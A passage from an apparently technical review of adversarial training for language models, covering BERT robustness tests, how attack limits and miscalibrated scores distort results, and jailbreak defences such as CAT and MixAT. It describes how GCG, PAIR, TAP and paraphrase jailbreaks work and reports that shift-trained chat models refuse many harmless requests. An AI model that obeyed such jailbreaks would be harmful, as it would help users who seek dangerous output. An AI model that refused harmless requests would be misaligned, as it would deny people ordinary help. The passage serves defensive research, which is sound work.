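| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Euclidean limit | Max-norm limit |
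|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 94.4 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Telephone | Telephone | 83.0 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| Telephone | Letters | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Telephone | Face-to-face | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

In every pairing, accuracy rises more on the new source than on the familiar one. The gains on new sources are only about 1 to 2 points, and Yi and colleagues give one score per setting, so no single row is conclusive. On SST-2, the 1.5-point gain means 13 more sentences classified correctly out of 872. But accuracy rises in all eight comparisons on new sources.

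Results are mixed on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are. With the Euclidean limit, the correlation with human ratings rose in two of four transfers and fell in the other two. Yi and colleagues also judge success by the gap between scores on familiar and new data, which can be misleading. In the transfer from video captions to image captions, adversarial training narrowed the gap from 14.4 to 13.8 points, but only because the score fell further on video captions than on image captions.

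### A theorem about shifted data

Yi and colleagues also prove that a model resistant to small input shifts must do well on data close to its training data. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which in one version is the farthest that any input has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that, averaged over the training texts, no shift of up to 2r changes the loss by more than κ. Then, with probability at least 1 − p:

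$$\Big|\max_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le r} L(Q)-L(P_n)\Big|\ \le\ \kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\ln 2+2\ln(1/p)}{n}}$$

L(Pₙ) is the average loss on n training texts, and L(Q) is the average loss under a distribution Q within distance r of the original distribution P. M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of values in one input, and D is the largest distance between two inputs. The idea is that a text from Q lies near some text from P, which lies near a training text if there are enough training texts. A model that is stable around its training texts should then also handle the text from Q.

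Yi and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that adversarial training produces such a model. The loss must vary smoothly with the parameters and the input, it must curve downward in every direction of the shift, and there must be no poor solutions where training can get stuck. If the best achievable adversarial loss is also close to zero, the expected loss on nearby data shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/T, where T is the number of training steps.

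The theorem does not explain the results on text. Yi and colleagues note that its bound becomes useless when the training and test distributions are far apart, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on cartoons and most pixels differ. The shift from short SST-2 sentences to long IMDB reviews is also distant, because nearly every token differs.

The bound is also far too loose for language models. A 128-token text in BERT-base has d = 98,304. Even with an exponent of 2, the bound would not fall below the largest possible loss until the training set had about 27 billion examples, and the small radii used for text make the exponent much larger. The theorem gives a reason to expect a link between stability and performance on nearby data, but the evidence for that link in text has to come from measured scores.

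### Broader robustness or better accuracy

These gains could mean that the models are broadly robust, or only that they are more accurate on all data, including hard data. Percentage-point gains are a poor way to tell which, because a model has more room to improve on a test where it makes more errors. A method that only improves general accuracy should remove about the same share of errors from standard and hard tests, while one that also adds robustness should remove a larger share from the hard tests.

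The next table compares these shares, treating 100 minus the score as the error. ALUM's baseline is the model with longer pretraining.

| Training | Ordinary test | Errors removed | Harder test | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALUM, BERT-base | SQuAD 1.1 | 12% | AddSent | 10% |
| ALUM, BERT-base | MNLI | 5% | ANLI | 4% |
| SMART, RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 9% | ANLI | 5% |
| Yang and colleagues, BERT-large | SQuAD 1.1 | 12% | AddSent | 6% |
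| FreeLB, RoBERTa-large | SQuAD 1.1 | 5% | AddSent | 13% |
| PGD, small BERT | MR | 9% | Yelp | 9% |
| PGD, small BERT | IMDB | 5% | Yelp | 10% |
| Yi and colleagues, Euclidean limit | SST-2 | 0% | IMDB | 14% |
| Yi and colleagues, Euclidean limit | IMDB | 9% | SST-2 | 12% |
| Yi and colleagues, Euclidean limit | Telephone | 1% | Face-to-face | 11% |

Most of the gains on the human-written tests come from better general accuracy. SMART, ALUM and Yang and colleagues' method remove a larger share of errors from the ordinary test than from the adversarial one. Yang and colleagues themselves credit their model's better AddSent score largely to its better performance on ordinary questions. FreeLB is the exception, but the share of errors it removes on SQuAD is based on a gain of just 0.3 points, so that comparison is imprecise. FreeLB also gained on items from ANLI and adversarial SQuAD in AdvGLUE's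 small samples.

In *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) penalised differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, as virtual adversarial training does. With a suitable penalty, BERT-base performed about as well as BERT-large on ordinary, adversarial and out-of-domain tests. This indirectly supports the same reading, because a general improvement, similar to that from using a larger model, would produce this result.

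The evidence for a benefit beyond higher accuracy is stronger on new sources of text, where Yi and colleagues' models improved even when their scores on familiar text barely changed. But *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) tested whether models did better on new data than their scores on familiar data would predict, and found no noticeable advantage from FreeLB or the random-noise methods of Aghajanyan and colleagues. How researchers adapted the pretrained model mattered more. The best fully fine-tuned model did no better on new data than the best model that only saw a few examples in its prompt, despite leading it by more than 10 points on SQuAD.

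*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) found major weaknesses in newer models using another kind of test, the contrast set. Contrast sets contain texts changed slightly so that the correct answer is different, which means a model must respond to the change. Embedding-space training rewards stable answers, so it could in principle lower accuracy on contrast sets, though none of the comparisons above tested this.

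Even a real gain in accuracy on new sources of text is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who replaces words. After PGD training, Altinisik and colleagues' IMDB model was more accurate on Yelp but easier for TextFooler to fool.

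## Whether the tests measure robustness at all

The result of an attack depends on the rules the experimenter sets as well as on the model. When Li and colleagues ran TextFooler against an ordinary BERT on AG News, the model's accuracy fell to 19.1 percent. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, used the same attack, dataset and type of model and measured 70.1 percent. The 51-point gap between these two undefended models is larger than any gain that FreeLB or FreeLB++ achieved in the tests above. On the fourth view, a score means little unless we know what the attacker was allowed to do.

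### Four limits on the attacker

Experimenters usually limit how much the edited text may differ from the original, how many replacements each word has, how many words may change, and how often the attacker may query the model.

Raising the similarity threshold leaves an attack fewer edits to try, so the model's accuracy under attack rises. Some attacks apply one threshold to the original and edited texts and another to each word and its replacement.

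Longer lists of replacements have the opposite effect, as Li and colleagues found when they chose their limit of 50 words. The source of the words also matters. Lu and colleagues gave their attacks a fixed set of substitutes, which may explain much of the high score they reported for an undefended model.

A tighter limit on the share of words an attack may change can greatly reduce its success rate. In *TextGrad*, TextFooler succeeded against an ordinary BERT on 14.6 percent of SST-2 texts when it could change at most 5 percent of the words, and on 86.7 percent when it could change up to 30 percent. Many attacks have no such limit and sometimes change every word.

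The query budget mostly affects which kinds of search are possible. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word, or 2,200 for an average AG News item, and TextFooler needed only 317 on average against their ordinary BERT. Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic search on short film reviews, keeping the other limits the same. The greedy search succeeded on 91.1 percent of reviews with 77 queries each, and the genetic search on 95.0 percent with 3,226. Li and colleagues' rule would allow only 1,000 queries for a 20-word review, fewer than a third of what the genetic search used.

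### Human judgements and stricter limits

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the edits preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original. Judges shown a mixture of real and edited short reviews told them apart 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

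TFAdjusted is a version of the TextFooler attack with stricter thresholds, set using human ratings. It searches in the same way but requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, up from 0.5, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts. It also rejects edits that add grammatical errors. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets.

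The table shows attack success rates against BERT, in percent. The last three columns show TFAdjusted with one check removed.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No text threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
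| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

If a model has a clean accuracy of 92 percent, the two success rates on IMDB correspond to accuracies under attack of about 14 and 79 percent. Stricter checks thus raise an undefended model's measured accuracy under attack by 65 points without changing the model, which leaves little room for a defence to raise it further. None of the tests of FreeLB-type models described above used these stricter checks. Li and colleagues' benchmark required a text similarity of only 0.84.

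Jin and colleagues had judged their own attack, TextFooler, more favourably. They asked people to label the original and edited versions of 100 film reviews and 100 SNLI sentence pairs, and the labels agreed for 92 percent of the reviews and 85 percent of the pairs. This is compatible with Morris and colleagues' result because an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its label. For example, TextFooler turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but still sounds positive. Only the label matters for a sentiment classifier, so Morris and colleagues' standard is stricter than necessary. But AdvGLUE's annotators, who also judged labels, rejected most of TextFooler's film-review examples, so the share of valid edits remains uncertain.

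Invalid edits also distort comparisons between defences, because a model gets a higher robustness score for keeping its prediction after an edit that changed the correct label. Training that makes a model less sensitive to words in general would then look like protection against synonym substitution.

The low success rates in the table don't show that BERT is safe. A strict threshold also rejects some good synonyms, and TFAdjusted doesn't try misspellings, which readers can often still understand. Valid attacks do exist. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned a negative prediction into a positive one.

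### Weak searches

An attack can fail because no harmful edit exists or because its search misses one. Lu and colleagues compared TextFooler with LocalSearch, which picks the most damaging replacement at each step and needs more queries. On IMDB, an ordinary BERT scored 36.2 percent under TextFooler and 3.5 percent under LocalSearch, so most of its apparent robustness came from TextFooler's weaker search.

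A weak search can also understate how much a defence helps. Lu and colleagues trained another BERT inside the convex hull of each word's synonyms, and it scored 65.0 percent under TextFooler and 58.5 percent under LocalSearch, the stronger attack. The undefended model's score fell much further, so the defence's measured gain rose from 28.8 to 55.0 points. However, the defence had the advantage of training on the attacker's substitutes.

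The search must also run against the defended model itself. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that edits found by attacking an ordinary model lowered the accuracy of a seemingly robust one, but by less than a well-designed direct attack did.

### Misleading scores

Most black-box attacks keep the replacements that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. If replacements hardly change that confidence, these attacks have little information to guide their search.

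Raina and colleagues showed how easily this can imitate robustness. A classifier computes a raw score lᵢ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number T, called the temperature, changes the confidence but not which label comes first:

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Suppose there are two labels and the correct one's logit leads by 3. At T = 1, its probability is 95.3 percent. If a replacement reduces the lead to 2, the probability falls to 88.1 percent, so the attacker can see that the replacement helped. At T = 0.1, the leads become 30 and 20, and both probabilities round to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit precision. The attacker can no longer see that the replacement helped, even though the model is no harder to fool.

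Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of a DeBERTa model trained on short film reviews. This didn't change the model's prediction for any text, but its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8 to 54.4 percent. They then let the attacker choose a new temperature that made the model's confidence realistic again, search for edits on the rescaled model, and try those edits on the original one. Accuracy fell back to 17.8 percent.

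The same thing can happen by accident. One adversarial training method gave 56.5 percent accuracy under TextFooler, but only 18.4 percent after recalibration. Raina and colleagues traced the effect to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding that step to PGD gave 58.0 percent accuracy before recalibration and 17.7 percent after.

Ordinary PGD and FreeLB don't seem to have this problem. PGD's average confidence on ordinary texts was 97.6 percent, almost the same as the undefended model's 97.1 percent. But both methods' gains in this experiment were small. FreeLB scored 19.5 percent under TextFooler, 1.7 points above the baseline, and gained between 1 and 5 points under three other attacks.

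### The voting ablation

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in SAFER and RanMASK. These defences classify altered copies of a text, and a developer can combine the results by averaging the copies' scores or by counting each copy's predicted label as a vote. The table shows percent accuracy on AG News.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler, averaged scores | TextFooler, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
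| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Switching SAFER from averages to votes adds 46.8 points, although the classifier is the same. Li and colleagues explain that when the copies differ little, nearly all vote the same way, so a harmful replacement often leaves the count unchanged until the majority flips. The third row supports this explanation. Its copies have 90 percent of their words hidden and differ greatly, so their votes should split more often. Voting adds only 10 points there.

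The choice between averaging scores and counting votes also changes the ranking of defences. FreeLB++, at 51.5 percent, beats SAFER when SAFER averages scores but trails it by 27 points when SAFER counts votes. Li and colleagues recommend averaging in tests because researchers have no effective attack on voting. Some of the gain from voting may still be real, and testing the voting version on edits found by attacking the averaged version would help to show how much.

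Random noise inside a model can have a similar effect. Li, Zhou and colleagues added random noise and a denoising layer to FreeLB++, and its accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose from 44.2 to 82.1 percent. They attribute part of the improvement to noisy scores, which make it harder for the attack to find the important words. The same model scored only 28.2 percent under SemAttack, which uses the model's gradients.

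### How adaptive the tests of FreeLB were

An adaptive attack runs against the defended model and takes account of how its defence works. Most tests of FreeLB-type models meet only the first condition. Li and colleagues and most later teams attacked each defended model, but with standard black-box attacks, which take no account of the defence. The AdvGLUE items and InfoBERT's TextFooler texts meet neither condition, because they were generated against other models.

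White-box attacks come closer to measuring robustness because they use the defended model's own gradients. *TextGrad* gives every word a probability of being changed and every candidate replacement a probability of being chosen, then uses gradients to improve both. A separate language model supplies the candidates. Against an ordinary BERT, a greedy search succeeded on 60.4 percent of AG News texts, while *TextGrad*'s search succeeded on 74.5 percent with the same candidates.

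The next table compares percentage-point gains in accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning. The SST-2 rows come from *TextGrad*, which trained PGD and FreeLB without a norm limit. The other rows come from Li, Zhou and colleagues.

| Dataset | Training | Gain under TextFooler | Gain under white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | FreeLB | 10.2 | 1.3 (TextGrad) |
| SST-2 | PGD | 7.7 | 4.1 (TextGrad) |
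| AG News | FreeLB++ | 44.5 | 10.8 (T-PGD), 16.7 (SemAttack) |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 36.5 | 12.5 (T-PGD), 2.1 (SemAttack) |

Every gain is smaller under the white-box attacks, usually by more than half. The gains on AG News remain substantial, so the larger search region does more than hinder black-box attacks. The gains on SST-2 and IMDB may shrink partly because both models keep so little accuracy under the strongest attacks.

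*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives the best counter-evidence. It describes a form of embedding-space training that needs less computation and tests it with GBDA, a white-box attack from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) that uses gradients to find the most harmful token replacements. Under this attack, the defended BERT's accuracy was 26 to 46 points higher than an ordinary BERT's on three datasets.

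Testing with GBDA alone can greatly overstate a defence's robustness, however. In *TextGrad*'s experiments on SST-2, GBDA succeeded on only 27.7 percent of texts against the convex-hull method ASCC, while the paper's new attack succeeded on 92.0 percent. Against FreeLB, GBDA succeeded on 67.4 percent and the new attack on about 92 percent. Resisting a single white-box attack is therefore not enough to establish robustness.

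An attacker who knew that a model had FreeLB training would look for edits outside the ball, such as distant synonyms or misspellings that split a word into several tokens. None of these tests used an attack that selects edits for being outside the ball. TextBugger's misspellings may fall outside it by chance, and in Li and colleagues' benchmark FreeLB++ resisted them about as well as it resisted TextFooler's synonyms. Zhu and colleagues also cite image research which found that stronger attackers could readily break models trained with short PGD searches like FreeLB's.

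### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations have covered more tasks but have mostly kept the old attacks. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran TextFooler and TextBugger with default settings and noted that the two main attack libraries contain only methods from before 2021. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four classification datasets. Across these 12 combinations, FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by 1.8 points on average. The largest gain was 9.2 points, and accuracy fell in three cases.

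These results are little evidence about a wide search. Wang and Lin nominally allowed a radius of 1, but they took five steps of length 0.03 from a start of size 0.05, so the shift could not grow much beyond 0.2. TextFooler's default settings also put no limit on the share of words changed, which makes the test very hard to pass. Ordinary models scored below 10 percent on three of the four datasets.

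The method that came first in their benchmark may owe much of its lead to misleading scores. It trains the model at a high temperature, as Raina and colleagues had proposed. On short film reviews, Wang and Lin's version raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9 to 49.4 percent. When Raina and colleagues recalibrated their models before attacking them, the gain on the same dataset was only from 18.8 to 26.8 percent. The versions of DeBERTa and the training temperatures also differed, so recalibration may not explain the whole difference.

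*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses FreeLB as a baseline, with its original radii and three steps. It tests defences for a Llama 3 model against standard versions of TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and a typo attack. One of the defences it proposes rejects a text when the model is too uncertain about its first output token. An adaptive attacker would look for edits that make the model confidently wrong, which the standard attacks don't do.

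### Combining attacks and allowing for chance

Developers usually report accuracy under each attack separately, but a real attacker can try several. Suppose two attacks each break 50 of 100 texts, with 30 texts in common. Together they break 50 + 50 − 30 = 70 texts. Accuracy is 50 percent under each attack and on average, but the worst-case accuracy, which counts only texts that survive both attacks, is 30 percent. With the same two scores, it could range from 0 percent, if the attacks broke different texts, to 50 percent, if they broke the same ones.

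Published averages therefore give only an upper limit on robustness. On IMDB, FreeLB++ averages 28.7 percent accuracy across Li, Zhou and colleagues' five attacks, but only 3.4 percent under one of them, SemAttack. If all five attacks used the same texts, the model classified at most 3.4 percent of those texts correctly under every attack. That figure is a fair measure of robustness only if SemAttack's edits didn't change the texts' correct labels, so strong attacks need human checks as much as weak ones do.

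Small test sets add uncertainty. If a model's accuracy is p on n randomly chosen texts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 50 percent accuracy on 1,000 texts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the usual 95 percent interval extends about 3.1 points either way. If two such models are tested on separate samples, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 2.2 points. Testing both on the same texts usually reduces that error. For example, if the first model alone gets 120 of the 1,000 texts right and the second alone gets 80 others right, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of 1.4. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs, and measuring that requires training with several random seeds.

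### A minimum protocol

A credible claim that embedding-space training protects a classifier against text edits would need at least the following:

1. **Fair baselines.** Train the defended model, an ordinary model and a model with tuned random noise on the same data, with several seeds each. The noise model shows whether the worst-case search matters.
2. **Stated limits.** Report all four limits on the attacker, and repeat the test with a looser and a stricter setting. As Li and colleagues recommend, the defence should have no access to the attacker's synonym set.
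3. **Valid edits.** Have people label a random sample of the successful edits without seeing the original label, and report how many keep it.
4. **Direct attacks.** Run every attack against every model, including a misspelling attack, a word-replacement attack and at least two white-box attacks. Increase the number of queries and restarts until the success rate stops rising.
5. **Usable scores.** Recalibrate each model's confidence before the search, average scores instead of counting votes, and average over any randomness in the model. Then test the edits on the unmodified model.
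6. **An informed attacker.** Include an attack by someone who knows the training method and looks for edits it doesn't cover.
7. **Complete results.** Use the whole test set or at least 1,000 texts, the same for every model. Report clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack and the share of texts that survive all of them, with margins of error.

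## The same question for chat models

Chat models write whole answers, which attackers try to make harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party has put instructions that the model should ignore in an email or web page it reads. Researchers have tried embedding-space training against both.

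The attacker has far more freedom here than in the word-replacement tests. An edited film review has to keep its meaning, but a jailbreak can be any text that produces the harmful answer, including text with many extra tokens. The norm ball around a request contains none of these longer prompts, so the training can protect against them only if it changes the model's behaviour well outside the ball.

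The correct response is easier to choose for a harmful request than for a classifier's input, because a refusal stays correct however the attacker words the request. It can still be the wrong training target if a shift in embedding space moves the harmful request close to a harmless one, because the model then learns to refuse both.

### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether resistance to embedding shifts carries over to jailbreaks written in text. They limited the shift of each token (‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i), whereas FreeLB limits the shift of the whole text. A 25-token prompt can therefore move by up to 5ε in total, and longer prompts by more. The main text gives ε as 5 to 10 percent of the average embedding length, but an appendix gives 30 percent for two models.

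The search is also targeted. FreeLB looks for any shift that raises the loss on the correct label, while this search takes ten gradient steps toward one particular harmful answer, ŷ. CAT (continuous adversarial training) then trains the model as follows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid X+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid X)\big]$$

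The first term raises the probability of a safe answer y, always the same one-sentence refusal. The second lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, seven for every harmful request, so it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The second term has no lower limit, and in early experiments it tended to dominate the other two until models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs on the first two terms.

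Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model, f₀, on the unshifted prompt:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid X+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid X)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid X)}$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. At that target, the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one should be about 7.4 times (e²) what they were in the original model without an attack. The loss rises again if h goes past the target, which discourages further drift.

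The main reason for using embeddings was to reduce computation. R2D2, an earlier method, trains on text suffixes that it finds with an attack called GCG. Each suffix takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, compared with 20 for an embedding shift. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2's full training run takes about 300 times as many passes as CAPO's and 700 times as many as CAT's.

### Attack success before and after

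Xhonneux and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The GCG attack appends a string of tokens, chosen with the model's gradients, to the request. AutoDAN evolves whole jailbreak texts. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's answers. The table shows attack success rates in percent, the percentage of 40 harmless requests answered, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

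| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 5.76 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 | 4.58 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
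| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 7.28 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 5.51 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 | 6.27 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 6.04 |

The training clearly protects against GCG, whose suffixes lie outside every ball used in training. It protects much less reliably against PAIR. CAT made no difference to PAIR's success rate on Phi-3 and little on Mistral. Each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful, and even a measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7 percent.

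A control run shows that the embedding shifts matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no shifts, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points when they included the shifts. This is better evidence for a real defence than most of the BERT papers offer. But they did not try random shifts of the same size, so the result does not show that training needs to search for worst-case shifts. Training with one search step worked at least as well against GCG as training with ten, but the one-step model scored somewhat lower on knowledge tests.

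They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and conclude that one can substitute for the other. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give, and the models were all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, so the correlation is weak evidence about other models or attacks like PAIR. Even in embedding space, an attack with no limit on its radius broke every model. Inside the ball, the training works as intended. It also did when Elimadi (2026) applied similar shifts to GPT-2 Small in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*.

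Common tests of knowledge can easily miss the loss of helpfulness because they leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, and models may refuse far more often when it is present. With the template, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions and R2D2 refused 308, while the original model refused none. MT-Bench scores fell for every defended model, by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

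### Adding text attacks to the training

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, argue that CAT leaves models open to reworded requests because it searches only around the original wording. Their method first has a language model paraphrase the harmful request persuasively, then searches for an embedding shift around the paraphrase:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta\ :\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

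R(x) is the set of paraphrases of request x. Because a paraphrase can have any length, it can reach points in embedding space that a shift from the original request cannot. Shifting the paraphrase then covers the points around it. In a fixed share of training batches, the search starts from the original request instead. A variant called DualAT trains on paraphrases and on shifted originals, but never on shifted paraphrases.

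The table shows percentages for Zephyr 7B. PAP uses persuasive paraphrases like those in MixAT's training, and TAP rewrites requests using a branching search. "Any attack" is the share of 40 requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. XSTest contains harmless questions that look like dangerous ones, and a high score means the model answers them.

| Training | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest |
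|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CAT, released model | 5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 70 | 50.8 |
| CAT, retrained | 12.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 55 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 55 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG texts | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on embedding shifts and training on paraphrases protect against different attacks. CAT does well against GCG but badly against rewording, and training on paraphrases alone does the reverse. Each method alone leaves about 70 percent or more of the requests open to at least one attack, while the two together leave 15 to 23 percent. Zhu, Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT when they combined FreeLB++ with edited texts.

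The result is even clearer on Llama 3 8B, where CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5 to 7.5 percent, but TAP's stayed at 47.5 and PAIR's rose from 67.5 to 70. Training on embedding shifts alone therefore gives this model little protection against an attacker who rewrites the whole request. MixAT reduced TAP's success rate on the same model to 2.5 percent.

Part of MixAT's advantage comes from training on the kind of paraphrase that PAP uses. That doesn't fully explain its results against TAP and PAIR, which search for new wordings. It is less certain whether shifting the paraphrases in embedding space beats training on paraphrases and embedding-space shifts separately, because MixAT's lead over DualAT on Zephyr is three requests out of 40.

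Results on XSTest suggest that over-refusal comes from training with embedding shifts. The model trained only on paraphrases answered 94 percent of the harmless questions, and every model trained with embedding shifts answered far fewer. On Llama 3, the model trained with CAT answered 48.4 percent and the one trained with MixAT 40.0 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for paraphrases alone. Training with shifts may teach a model to refuse harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, as one would expect if some shifted embeddings no longer represent a harmful request.

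PAIR's success rate also varies widely between research teams. PAIR succeeded against the CAT version of Zephyr on 10 percent of requests in Xhonneux and colleagues' test and on 42.5 percent in Dékány and colleagues' test of a released model. Against R2D2, it succeeded on 60 percent for the first team and 7.5 percent for the second.

### A theory based on in-context learning

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on shifts inside a ball can reduce the success of suffixes outside it. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In the paper's setting, each prompt contains N examples, followed by a new vector. Each example pairs a vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ that depends linearly on it, and the model must predict the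 number for the new vector. The linear rule differs from prompt to prompt.

The model is a single attention layer without softmax, which makes the mathematics tractable. It first multiplies each input vector by an embedding matrix W. In training, an adversary shifts each example's embedding, Wxᵢ, by up to ε. In testing, the attacker instead changes the last M input vectors, each by up to ρ. These vectors represent a jailbreak suffix.

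Fu and Wang could not solve the adversarial training problem exactly, so they replaced its loss with a larger one that has a closed-form solution. They then showed that the solution's expected error under attack, R, satisfies:

$$R\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and O(·) hides constant factors. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius gives a smaller bound. For example, if there are two singular values, both equal to 1, and we ignore the factor that contains ρ, the fraction falls from 2/2 = 1 at ε = 1 to 2/17, or about 0.12, at ε = 2.

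The fraction also depends on the singular values. With values of 0.5 and 1.5, which also average 1, the fraction at ε = 1 is 4.8 instead of 1, because large values raise the numerator and a small minimum lowers the denominator. Fu and Wang conclude that a robust model should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small.

### What the theory leaves out

The solution itself shows a limit of this explanation. If U holds the example inputs, Y their numbers, Λ the covariance of the inputs, and Γ a matrix that depends on Λ and N, the trained model predicts:

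$$\hat y=\frac1N\,Y U^\top W^\top\big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2 I\big)^{-1}W\Lambda\,x_{\text{new}}$$

The ε² term acts like the penalty in ridge regression. For a fixed W, a very large ε pushes every prediction toward zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer to every input, with or without an attack. The O(1) term in the bound does not shrink as ε grows, so the bound still allows for this model's error. The equivalent chat model would refuse every request.

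The attacks in the theory are also continuous. The attacker changes existing vectors by a limited amount, and a linear map turns each limited change of input into a limited change of embedding, so it is natural for resistance in one space to carry over to the other. The theory does not cover real attackers, who add tokens or rewrite the request. Its model also predicts a number instead of generating text, and its adversary only raises the error instead of aiming for a particular answer. Lowering an upper bound on the error also does not prove that the error itself falls.

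Even in the theory, the radius matters little when it is much smaller than the smallest singular value. Fu and Wang's experiments used ε = 0.05, whose fourth power is about 0.000006. In the example with two singular values of 1, this radius would barely change the bound.

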